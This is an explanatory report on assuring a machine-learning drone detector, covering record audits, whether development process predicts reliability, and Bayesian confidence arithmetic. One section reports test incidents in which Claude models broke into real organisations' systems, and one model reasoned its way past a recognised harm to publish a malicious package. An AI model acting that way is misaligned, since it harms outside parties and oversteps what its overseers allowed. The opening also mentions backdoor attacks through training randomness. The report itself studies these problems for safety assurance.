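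These proofs show what an attacker could do, not that anyone has done it to a military system. The stronger one covers a particular family of learning methods, so it does not settle what an inspector could find in a modern video detector. It still gives a customer worried about this attack reason to ask for records of how the developers generated their random numbers. The customer could also supply its own numbers or supervise the training. Supervision costs much more than reading a log, but the log would come from the developers under suspicion. If they built the detector on another company's model, the customer would have to ask the same questions about that company.

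### Faults that appear only when the system runs

The test set-up can need an audit as much as the model does. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that test environments meant to be sealed off had been connected to the internet by mistake, and that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

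An auditor who read only the paperwork for those tests would have found it consistent. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments, had left the connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic discovered the open connection by reviewing what Claude had done in 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to the break-ins. A technician could have found it earlier by trying to reach an outside website, but that also means testing the environment instead of reading about it.

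The models in these runs also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published it. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Even so, it is hard to see how an auditor could have predicted from training logs or data records which model would stop.

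Simpler models can also have faults that their records do not show. The developers of the detector might have separated their footage properly, checked every label and tested only once. In service, a weak radio link could still compress the video until the red cross on a roof disappears, or operators could learn to ignore a warning that appears too often. Each component might meet its own specification, and the fault would appear only when they were used together.

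A record can sometimes reveal a possible problem, but only a test can show whether it matters. Kapoor and Narayanan mention models that learned to recognise pneumonia in images from one hospital and then performed poorly on images from another, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. A reviewer could have learned from a data record that every training image came from one hospital, but would have needed a test to find out whether the models would lose accuracy elsewhere, and how much.

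The 14 snow clips in the detector's training footage likewise give a risk owner good reason to worry, but the detector might still cope well with snow. A short trial could show whether it fails badly. If it wrongly marks 1 ambulance in 10 in snow, testers who film 30 independent encounters have a 96% chance of seeing at least one error.

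## Does a good development process predict good behaviour?

An audit that finds only 14 snow clips gives the risk owner a reason to doubt the detector, but an audit that finds no problems is harder to interpret. It may mean that the detector is likely to work, or only that its developers keep good records. Engineers who build safety-critical software, such as flight controls and pacemakers, have argued for decades about how much a good process reveals about the product, with strong opinions but limited data.

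### The case against relying on process

In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford imagine a regulator who certifies baby walkers the way regulators certify software. The manufacturer would submit its requirements, design reviews, list of materials, test plan and test results, and the regulator would evaluate these documents. Real regulators test the walker themselves using methods from a US standard, such as measuring the force needed to tip a walker that has run into an obstacle.

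Wassyng and colleagues object that a process offers only a statistical guarantee about a company's products as a whole. If nine in ten of a supplier's detectors meet their limits, the supplier has a good process, but the risk owner has to decide about a single detector, which could be one that doesn't meet them. Wassyng and colleagues compare certification by process to a murder trial based solely on circumstantial evidence.

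They also explain why software engineers turned to process. Engineers could not agree on what to measure in a finished program and could not test it completely, so they collected layers of supporting evidence and hoped these would add up to proof. Both difficulties remain, which weakens the comparison with baby walkers. Even for baby walkers, product tests have gaps. The tipping tests do not measure whether a baby will roll down the stairs, and Canada eventually banned baby walkers.

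The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but considers the correlation too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. The council warns that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software. It explains that process evidence works better in a factory that makes thousands of identical bolts. Inspectors there test a sample to measure the quality of the process, which in turn determines the quality of the untested bolts. Software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so evidence about one program rarely applies to another.

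Jackson's (2013) examples of process evidence in *5 criteria for credibility* include the statements that engineers built a system using IEC 61508 and that a quality team reviewed the requirements. He calls these arguments "by delegation" and gives them "minimal credibility". He seems to mean that the reader has to trust someone else's procedure without being shown why the system is safe.

Jackson thinks such arguments are acceptable for consumers but not for producers. A kettle buyer has little choice but to trust the safety mark, whereas the manufacturer can open the kettle and inspect it. An armed force falls between the two, because it can write a right of inspection into the contract. *Sufficient Evidence Building Certifiably Dependable Systems* lists Jackson as chair of the National Research Council's committee, so his talk and the council's report should not count as two independent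 opinions.

### The case for a supporting role

None of these critics would ignore process entirely. The National Research Council thinks an assurance case will inevitably appeal to evidence about process, for example to show that the deployed software is the same as what engineers tested.

Wassyng and colleagues agree that a company needs a good process, but they want certifiers to judge what the process produced. Developers would deliver a fixed set of documents with the program, and certifiers would evaluate these without considering how the developers had actually worked. This could suit a requirements document, which a reader can assess on its merits, but it would not suit the claim that the detector's developers never saw the verification footage, because a log kept at the time and one written afterwards might look the same.

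Their best example is the emergency shutdown software at the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario. For the redesigned version, engineers expressed the required behaviour in mathematical tables and used software tools to verify the design against them. The regulator commented on the process but mainly evaluated a set of documents agreed in advance. Licensing went much more smoothly than it had for the original system, for which the regulator had received more than twenty large binders of proofs.

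Habli and Kelly would keep process in the argument but make its role explicit. In a 2006 paper and in *Achieving Integrated Process and Product Safety Arguments* (2007), they propose that a safety case should rest on evidence about the product, supported by a process argument that explains why that evidence should be trusted. For the detector, the claim about the 600 clean encounters would have its own argument about who chose the footage, how competent the labellers were and whether the scoring software counted correctly. If somebody later found a bug in the scoring software, the risk owner could see which claims depended on it.

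Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, finds weaknesses both in relying on compliance with standards and in writing one's own assurance case. The standards disagree with one another, and some people who write their own cases ignore the experience collected in those standards. He thinks it sensible to combine the two approaches.

Kelly uses what he calls the 4+1 principles of software safety to find where confidence is lost. The first four require engineers to define safety requirements that address the hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them into more detailed ones, show that the software satisfies them, and deal with any hazardous behaviour the design introduces. The last is that confidence in all of this should match the software's contribution to risk. The detector's test mainly checks whether the software satisfies its requirement. A perfect score would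 not show that 1 in 1,000 was a safe limit, or that anyone had considered what happens when the marks appear on the screen too late.

### Evidence from the C-130J

The best-known measurements come from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft made by Lockheed. When Britain chose to buy it, the Ministry of Defence asked for extensive static analysis of its software, in which analysts examine the code without running it.

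Developers had worked to DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, which sets five levels of rigour according to how much harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level B is for the next most serious. Level A differs mainly in requiring more thorough test coverage. For example, if a program lowers the landing gear when the aircraft is both low and slow, Level A tests have to show that each condition can change the decision on its own.

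Andy German of the defence company QinetiQ reported in CrossTalk (2003), a US journal on defence software, that the analysts found no discernible difference in anomalies between Level A software and software developed less rigorously. They should have found fewer in Level A software if the extra rigour made code better. The National Research Council used an earlier version of the same work, German and Mooney's *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis* (2001), to suggest that the extra coverage does not significantly improve the chance of finding the serious defects that remain.

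German also gave anomaly rates for different programming languages:

| Language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines, worst program | Average | Best, from automatically generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| SPARK (a restricted form of Ada that tools can check mathematically) | – | 4 | – |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

Dewi Daniels, who led one of the Lloyd's Register analysis teams that produced the data, rejects German's conclusion. In the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) explained that time was short, so the analysts had to examine the code before the developers had tested it. Daniels added that some of the code may have completed the DO-178B checks, but most had not. The analysis therefore cannot show how many faults those checks leave behind, even though its results look bad for process.

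The analysts also reported everything they found. In an earlier post, *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (2014), Daniels recalled roughly seven categories of defect, from faults that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in documents.

According to Daniels, the program with 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines came from a supplier that had never written safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The engineer who reviewed it for certification rejected it, and Lockheed bought a replacement elsewhere. The worst figure in the table therefore describes a program that failed certification. Thomas (2019), who had cited the analysis earlier in the discussion, replied that German's article had "certainly misled" him.

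Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK* gives a conflicting account. It says that another company, Aerosystems, analysed the software after certification and found significant safety-critical errors in Level A code. Aerosystems examined about half of the software, so both accounts could be partly right. But Praxis sold the SPARK tools, and its figures differ from German's. Praxis puts Ada's error rate at ten times SPARK's and C's at ten times Ada's, while German's averages put Ada's at about six times SPARK's and C's at between one and seven times Ada's.

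Even if the analysts had waited for all the tests to finish, comparing Level A with Level B would be a weak test of process. The two levels share most of their requirements, so the comparison measures only the benefit of Level A's extra rigour, and no program in the study was built without the standard. Language and supplier also made a large difference. The worst program had 125 times the anomaly rate of the SPARK program, and Daniels remembers that the best C program did better than the average Ada one. Variation that large could easily hide a moderate benefit from Level A.

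SPARK's advantage is easier to believe because its tools reject whole classes of mistake before anyone runs the code. However, there was only one SPARK program, and its developers had also specified it mathematically, so we cannot tell how much of the advantage came from the language rather than the specification or the team.

### Maturity levels and certificates

Other researchers have compared projects by their rating on the Capability Maturity Model, which scores an organisation's software process from 1 to 5. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from one large company and found that higher maturity was associated with higher quality.

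Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, examined 7,545 defects from projects at a major software firm. Defects were less likely to be severe where the process was more advanced. The benefit was larger for big or complex systems but smaller when the requirements were unclear or incomplete. This matters for machine learning, which developers often choose because they cannot write complete requirements.

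These studies are better evidence for process than the C-130J is against it, but they cannot show that process caused the improvement. A company that invests in its process may also hire better programmers and buy better tools. Defect counts also depend on how hard people look, so a careful team may record more defects than a careless team with worse software. Results from one company may not apply to others, especially those that adopt the process only to win a contract.

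The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, spread partly because some government agencies require it in contracts. According to the National Research Council, the evaluation of Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system under the scheme cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. Attackers and researchers found many vulnerabilities in Windows 2000 both before and after it passed.

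For its successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft added steps such as static analysis and threat modelling, in which developers work out how someone might attack the system. The new version had about half as many critical vulnerabilities in the field, even before it had undergone Common Criteria evaluation. The two products differed in other ways, so this is a case history rather than a controlled comparison. One member of the council's committee had also taken part in this work at Microsoft.

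Static analysis and threat modelling are also process steps, so this case is not evidence against process in general. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, and the Common Criteria evaluators did not examine the software at that level. They mostly read documents about security features such as access control. A certificate can therefore be accurate and still be poor evidence about the failures a buyer cares about. A risk owner offered a certificate for the detector should ask whether the examiners looked at anything that could affect how it handles ambulances.

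### Certified software in service

Supporters of process can point to the safety record of airliners. The first version of DO-178 appeared in 1982, and in 2007 the National Research Council judged that aircraft software seemed to have done well in avoiding major loss of life, at least compared with fields such as medical devices. The permitted failure rates are far too low for testing to have established that record beforehand.

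The council did not accept the record as proof that the standard's individual requirements are necessary or cost-effective. Airliners have pilots, backup systems and other protection against faulty software. In February 2005, an engine on an Airbus A340 lost power because faulty software logic left a failed fuel computer in control when a working backup was available. The pilot diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely. Six months later, a software flaw in a Boeing 777 contributed to warnings that the aircraft was flying both too fast and too slowly. It climbed 2,000 feet while the pilot was trying to descend, but he also landed safely. The operator of a drone detector may have far fewer chances to recover from an error.

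Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its designers had specified. Developers can perfectly follow a process for turning requirements into code and still produce a dangerous system if the requirements are wrong. The National Research Council had identified mistakes in requirements as by far the largest class of software problem, and cited a study of fatal accidents that attributed only 3% to coding errors.

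Compliance also varies with who assesses it. In a survey the council cites, 76% of respondents acknowledged that approving authorities were inconsistent with one another. The current version of the standard, DO-178C, does not convert compliance into a failure rate. It gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data because such methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to the passage quoted by Holloway (2013) in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*.

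The airline record supports the conclusion that strict standards, experienced reviewers, cautious designs, trained pilots and accident investigation have together made conventional software safe enough to fly. A defence supplier that adopts only the paperwork therefore cannot claim the same record.

### The Nimrod safety case

British defence has its own example of misplaced confidence in paperwork. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case, QinetiQ had advised on it and a Ministry of Defence team had accepted it.

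The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that followed. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that escaped fuel had probably met a hot-air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The safety case should have identified this danger, but it was full of errors. He found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

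An auditor who checked only that the documents existed and had the right signatures would have missed the problem. However, the people involved were confident because of how the aircraft had behaved. Thirty years of flying had not exposed the danger, and that long record made them less inclined to look for it. The same could happen with the detector if an engineer saw its 600 clean encounters and rushed the hazard analysis.

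An auditor can look for signs that people did the work seriously. A useful hazard log will probably contain at least one hazard that led to a design change, and a useful review will contain objections and the developers' answers to them. If every entry in the detector's log was closed on the same afternoon without any change to the system, the log is weak evidence even if it looks complete.

### What carries over to machine learning

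In conventional software, it is clear how a good process leads to good behaviour, because developers can trace requirements into code. DO-178C requires this, according to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. For example, if a drone must stay inside a fixed area, a detailed requirement might be that the software compares the drone's position with the boundary ten times a second, which would take a few lines of code. A reviewer can find those lines, check that they are correct and look for other code that might interfere with them. A record that a competent reviewer did so is a good reason to expect the drone to stay inside the boundary.

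A reviewer can trace the detector's requirement about ambulances to the training data but no further, because they cannot point to the parameters that implement it. No one could write a table like Darlington's that defines what an ambulance looks like in every picture, either. Good training data shows that the developers aimed for the right behaviour, but the data underspecifies that behaviour, so the model may have learned something else.

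The direct inference from good process to good behaviour is therefore weaker for a learned model than for ordinary code, where it was already disputed. The supporting role that Habli and Kelly give process evidence is much less affected. For example, keeping the verification footage away from the developers protects the test result in the same way whether a person wrote the software or a computer trained it.

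Machine learning also weakens one objection to relying on process evidence. The National Research Council pointed out that software developers rarely make the same thing twice. With machine learning, however, developers can rerun a training program as often as the budget allows. The detector's developers could train 20 copies from different random starting points and test each one. If six failed a test on snow footage, the risk owner would know that the process was unreliable in those conditions, even if the copy being offered had passed.

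If all 20 passed, the formula for error-free tests gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 7 of the models this process produces would fail the same test. This result is modest, but it measures the process, which a conventional software project can seldom do. It covers only the part of the process that a computer repeats. All 20 models would be trained on the same data, with the same wrong labels and without whatever kinds of weather the developers had forgotten.

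Researchers have also measured how some individual steps affect a model's behaviour, as in the retinal study, where adjudicated labels reduced errors. A record that the detector's developers took such a step is more informative than a general statement that they complied with a standard, although the size of the effect may differ for drone video.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested if complying with a whole process predicts how machine-learning models perform in the field. Airbus's exercise with the draft aviation standard did not, because it had no trained models to compare. A proper study would need many fielded models with similar tasks. Assessors would score each project's process before the model entered service, without knowing its test results, and researchers would later count the model's errors. The researchers would have to allow for differences in supplier skill and task difficulty,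 the kinds of difference that make the C-130J data hard to interpret. They should also compare models with equal test scores, because a risk owner who already has the score needs to know whether the process record adds any information.

Armed forces are well placed to run such a study, since they can require suppliers to keep records and can monitor systems in service. Counting the errors would be the difficult part, because some may never be discovered, such as when the detector wrongly marks an ambulance and the operator believes it.

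## How much can process evidence add to test results, in numbers?

Until somebody runs such a study, a risk owner cannot look up how much a good process record should raise confidence in a detector, so an assessor has to judge it. The Bayesian approach shows how much that judgement affects the final answer, and how much more testing would make up for a less favourable judgement.

In this approach, confidence in a claim is the probability that the assessor assigns to it. The assessor uses process evidence to help set the prior confidence, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the test results.

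### Updating on the test results

Suppose, for simplicity, that the detector's error rate is either 1 in 10,000, which is well within the limit, or 1 in 1,000, which is right at the limit. By the formula for error-free tests, the detector has a 94.2% chance of completing 600 encounters without an error at the lower rate and a 54.9% chance at the higher rate. An error-free test is therefore about 1.7 times as likely at the lower rate.

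By Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies the odds on the better rate by that ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × 1.7

An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1. The clean test raises them to about 15.4 to 1, which is 94%. An assessor who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, finishes at 63%.

| Prior confidence in the better rate | After 600 clean encounters | After 3,000 clean encounters | After one error in 600 |
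|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 94% | 15% |
| 75% | 84% | 98% | 34% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% | 61% |

To end up 95% confident, an assessor needs prior confidence of about 92% with 600 clean encounters, but only about 56% with 3,000. The longer test also removes most of the disagreement between assessors. An assessor who starts at 50% and one who starts at 90% are still 31 points apart after 600 clean encounters, but only 6 points apart after 3,000.

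A single error is strong evidence that the detector has the worse error rate, because an error in any one encounter is ten times as likely at that rate. The 599 clean encounters restore some confidence, but an assessor who started out 90% confident in the better rate still drops to 61%, whatever the developers decide to do about the error.

The same arithmetic can express process evidence as an equivalent number of test encounters. Raising a probability from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine. Each clean encounter multiplies them by about 1.0009, so the same increase takes about 2,440 clean encounters. An assessor who lets the process record justify that increase is giving it about four times as much weight as the entire test.

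The record would deserve this much weight only if projects whose detectors have the better rate were nine times as likely to produce it as projects whose detectors have the worse rate. If 90% of the better projects would produce a record this good, but so would 30% of the worse ones, the ratio is only three. That would raise an assessor's confidence in the better rate from 50% to 75% before the test, and to 84% after it. If careless developers can produce equally tidy records, the ratio is close to one and the record adds almost nothing.

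### Doubt that testing cannot remove

These figures assume that the test represents the conditions in which the system will be used. Suppose the planners left snow out of the ODD because they expect the operation to end by autumn, and there is a 5% chance that they are wrong. The testers filmed in the conditions the planners described, so the test result would be the same whether or not the planners are right, and more summer footage would not reduce the 5%.

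If the assessor counts the claim as false whenever the ODD description is wrong, the final confidence is 95% of the figure in the table. An assessor who started at 90% and saw 600 clean encounters finishes at 89% instead of 94%. With 3,000 clean encounters the result is 94%, and no number of clean encounters can raise it above 95%.

That assumption is harsh, since the detector might work in snow anyway. If the assessor gives it a 50% chance of working in snow, the ceiling rises to 97.5%. But a better forecast of how long the operation will last might help more than further testing in summer. Reducing the doubt about the ODD from 5% to 1% would raise the result after 600 clean encounters from 89% to 93%, almost as high as filming another 2,400 encounters would.

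Even when the ODD description is right, people may sometimes use the system outside it. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include this in the error rate. They assume that the system always fails outside its ODD, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything that might happen there. If q is the share of uses outside the ODD and t is the failure rate inside it, the overall rate is at most:

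t × (1 − q) + q

In one example, software that recognises stop signs on German roads may miss no more than 0.002 of them. The engineers estimate a 0.0005 chance that the software will be used outside the conditions it was built for, such as when a car crosses into France or the authorities redesign the sign. The tests therefore have to show a failure rate of no more than about 0.0015.

The effect on the detector would be larger because its limit is stricter. If 1 encounter in 2,000 falls outside the ODD, half of the permitted errors are used up, and the number of error-free encounters needed for 95% confidence doubles from about 3,000 to about 6,000. If 1 in 1,000 falls outside, no amount of testing inside the ODD is enough. Kläs and colleagues note that engineers usually need expert judgement as well as statistics to estimate q, and the judgement should be pessimistic.

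### The least favourable prior

The obvious weakness of the calculation with two error rates is that an assessor can make the same test look weak or strong by choosing different rates. If the worse rate had been 1 in 200, a detector with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing the test. The clean result would then have raised an assessor's confidence that the detector had the better rate from 50% to 95%, instead of to 63%.

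The error rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so a complete prior gives a probability to every range of possible rates. Few people have opinions that detailed. Treating all rates as equally likely is far from neutral about the detector, because it implies only a 0.1% chance, before any test, that the detector meets its limit of 1 in 1,000. After 600 encounters without an error, that chance rises to 45%. Under the same prior, as Littlewood and Wright (2007) note in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, 4,602 tests without a failure give 99% confidence in that limit.

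Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they are willing to defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the error rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower." Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method reports the lowest final confidence that any of them gives (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022).

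For the detector, the least favourable prior is easy to find. The 90% all goes on exactly 1 in 10,000, because within the range the assessor has accepted, that is the rate least likely to produce a clean test. The remaining 10% goes just above 1 in 1,000, because a detector with that rate breaks the limit but has the best chance of passing anyway. If θ is the prior confidence, a is the rate the assessor has asserted, b is the limit and n is the number of clean encounters, the confidence that the detector meets its limit is at least:

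θ(1 − a)^n / [θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With 600 clean encounters this comes to 94%, the same as before. The two error rates, though a simplification, therefore give the most cautious answer consistent with that one statement, for an assessor who will assert nothing more.

Process evidence is much more useful if it supports a claim stronger than the requirement. Suppose the assessor says only, "I am 90% confident that the detector meets its limit of 1 in 1,000." The least favourable prior then puts 90% of the probability exactly at the limit and 10% just above it. No practical test can tell those rates apart, so confidence stays at 90% however many clean encounters follow.

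Nobody is likely to believe that the error rate must be one of two exact values. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls priors that assume this "degenerate", and shows that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior. An assessor who finds the result too pessimistic can therefore add statements about the prior, if evidence supports them.

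*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for tests that resemble one another. It finds that if the other evidence is weak, an assessor who takes the least favourable view may eventually become less confident in the system as the run of successful tests gets longer.

A simplified version for the detector shows how this can happen. Suppose the assessor cannot rule out that the testers filmed one ambulance repeatedly. If those encounters all have the same outcome, a detector with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of making no errors in a test of any length. A detector with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 37% chance of making no errors across 10,000 different ambulances. Under a prior that pairs the worse rate with repetitive tests and the better rate with independent ones, 10,000 clean encounters would lower confidence in the better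 rate from 90% to 77%.

The prior is peculiar, but the assessor has said nothing to rule it out. A collection log showing that the ambulances were different would rule it out, and the clean encounters would again be evidence for the detector.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to machine learning. It divides a model's generalisation error (its error on new inputs) into parts and tries to match each development activity to the part it should reduce. For the detector, collecting more snow footage might reduce the error from having too few examples, while choosing a different type of model might reduce the error from the limits of the old one. The calculation needs only one statement of confidence about the generalisation error to start, and operational data can then update that confidence.

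This gives process evidence a clear place in the calculation, but an assessor can know which error an activity should reduce without knowing by how much. The framework's example of a starting figure comes from verifying the robustness of the finished model, not from records of how developers built it. The framework's creators offer it as a supplement to other safety arguments and had not yet tried it on concrete cases.

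### When two arguments share an assumption

An assessor might prefer to treat the process record and the test as separate arguments for the same claim. If each leaves a 12% doubt, the assessor can multiply the two to get a remaining doubt of 1.4% only if the weaknesses in one argument are unrelated to those in the other.

Littlewood and Wright studied this problem with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities for how each depends on the others. They considered two arguments for the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. One is a long test without failures, and the other is a successful mathematical verification of the program against its specification. Verification is more rigorous than an audit of the detector's records, but the same method can relate an audit to test results.

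The test depends on an oracle, which the testers use to judge whether an output is right. For the detector, the oracle is the set of labels. Verification depends on the specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a faulty oracle misses every failure and that any program passes verification against a faulty specification. The two faults may well occur together, because somebody who misunderstands what the system is for can get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

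In their most encouraging example, each argument alone leaves a doubt of 12% and the two together leave 4.5%. The second argument is clearly worth having, but the remaining doubt is about three times the 1.4% obtained by multiplying the two individual doubts.

The gain is smaller when the faults are more likely to coincide. In another example, the expert believes the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and that there is a 10% chance both are wrong. If the faults were independent, the chance of both would be 4%. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and testing alone leaves 7.4%. Using both leaves 6.2%, so adding verification to testing removes only about one percentage point of doubt.

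Two extreme cases show how much this overlap matters. In both, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and verification is infallible when the specification is right. The final doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is certain to be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is certain to be wrong whenever the specification is. An expert could easily estimate the 20% without considering the overlap.

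For the detector, the shared assumption might be a definition of an ambulance that leaves out pickup trucks. An outside expert's review of the definition would help both arguments, but a second audit against the same definition would probably help neither.

A second piece of favourable evidence can even lower confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, prior confidence is 80%. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so an expert who already had the test result would lose confidence on learning that the verification had succeeded.

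This happens because the expert in the example thinks a program has less than a 1% chance of passing verification if the specification is right, but is certain to pass if the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04%, after the tests alone, to 3.7%.

An audit of the detector could have the same effect. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the ODD omits something important, and the assessor is 90% confident in the detector if it does not. If the assessor again counts the claim as false whenever the ODD is incomplete, overall confidence is 85.5%. An auditor then compares the training data with the ODD and finds no gaps. If only one project in five would pass this audit with a complete ODD, but every project would pass with an incomplete one, the chance that the ODD is incomplete rises from 5% to 21%. Confidence in the detector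 can then be no higher than 79%, even if the audit removed every other doubt.

Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts hold beliefs like those in their example, and they concede that some of its figures, such as near certainty that the specification is right, look unrealistic. They could not find an example of the reverse, in which adding clean tests to a helpful verification lowers confidence, but in one case 19,921 clean tests raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%. They were surprised that such a simplified model could behave so strangely, and took this as a warning against filling a larger network with experts' figures and trusting the result.

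### Where does a figure such as 90% come from?

The calculations are only as reliable as the prior confidence, and there is very little data from which to set it. One possible source is the supplier's track record. If 18 of its last 20 detectors proved to have the better error rate, 90% would be a natural estimate. But with so few detectors, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so the assessor's confidence after 600 clean encounters could be anywhere from 79% to 99%. Somebody would also have had to measure the error rates of all 20 detectors, and rates this low take thousands of encounters each to measure.

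Without a track record, the assessor has to judge the development practices. Rushby (2006), in *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?*, found little evidence showing which of the practices that standards prescribe are effective, or that doing more of them is better.

Kläs and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving most process evidence out of the calculation. In their view, good development can remove faults, but it does not produce evidence of how often the remaining faults will cause failures. They present the excluded evidence in a separate part of the assurance case, which argues that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The numerical part uses test results, the quality of the test data, the chance of use outside the ODD and any monitoring during operation.

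Under this scheme, the detector's excellent training records would add nothing to the 600 encounters, and the developers would have to film more ambulances. That seems too strict if the records show, for example, that the developers trained it on thousands of varied ambulances, because such evidence must be worth something, even if nobody knows how much. But the scheme does prevent a programme from using a generous prior to compensate for a lack of test data.

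An assessor can also run the calculation backwards, to find how confident people would need to be from the process record before counting the test results. To reach 95% confidence in the better rate after 600 clean encounters, they would need prior confidence of about 92%. The risk owner can then ask whether a record with only 14 snow clips could justify that figure. With 3,000 clean encounters, the required prior falls to 56%, which is much easier to defend. The prior is still just as subjective, but people only have to agree on whether it is above or below the required figure.

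### Can assessors trust calculated confidence?

A complete assurance case may contain hundreds of claims, and several researchers have proposed techniques for calculating confidence in all of them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, NASA report 2016, journal article 2017) examines twelve of these techniques. Five use Bayesian belief networks. Most of the others use Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, which keeps separate scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

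Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see if the answers stayed sensible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example, and the third had one that was not suitable for this kind of test.

In one of their cases, an argument covers 21 hazards and the evidence about one is very bad. The calculated support for the claim that the system is safe falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards hides the problem. When they describe 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the support drops to 0.08. With another technique, cutting confidence that the list of hazards is complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowers confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

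A third case involves process evidence, using a technique that rates a hazard log by asking, among other things, whether someone independent verified it and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers known to be incompetent, one who writes the log and one who verifies it. Their long history of failure counts as information about their competence. Every answer is "yes", so the technique gives the log a very high rating.

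Graydon and Holloway accept that the underlying probability theories may be sound, but they object that nobody has shown that ordinary safety analysts get trustworthy results from these techniques, or identified a reliable source for the input figures. The inventors of two techniques offered some evidence from users, an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, but neither study established that the confidence figures were right. Until somebody establishes this, Graydon and Holloway see no justification for using any of the techniques to decide whether to field a critical system.

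Their review leaves out Littlewood and Wright's network because it was meant for studying arguments, not assessing them. The simple calculation for the detector is not among the twelve techniques either. That calculation avoids combining hundreds of claims, but it still needs a prior confidence that nobody can check.

Practitioners seem to share these doubts. The 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) generally preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones.

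Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give the most detailed reply, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. (Rushby had found little evidence for prescribed practices in 2006.) They accept that the figures are subjective judgements and limit how assessors may use them. Assessors first look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and then check that the argument is logically sound. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes.

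In the case with 21 hazards, assessors would therefore reject the argument when they saw the bad evidence, before reaching the calculation. For the incomplete list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply assessors' confidence that the developers have eliminated the listed hazards by their confidence that the list is complete, so 90% and 85% give 76.5%. Assessors with only 0.1% confidence in the list would reject the argument outright. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it contrived to divide the hazards differently and keep the same confidence in each part, because each smaller part would usually have less evidence to support it.

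They have also changed their own methods, which used to multiply confidence at every step of an argument or add up the doubts. This always produced very low confidence in the top-level claim. For example, multiplying 99% confidence across fifty independent claims gives only 61%. They now choose the calculation according to how the claims are related, such as whether they cover separate hazards or provide different evidence about the same one.

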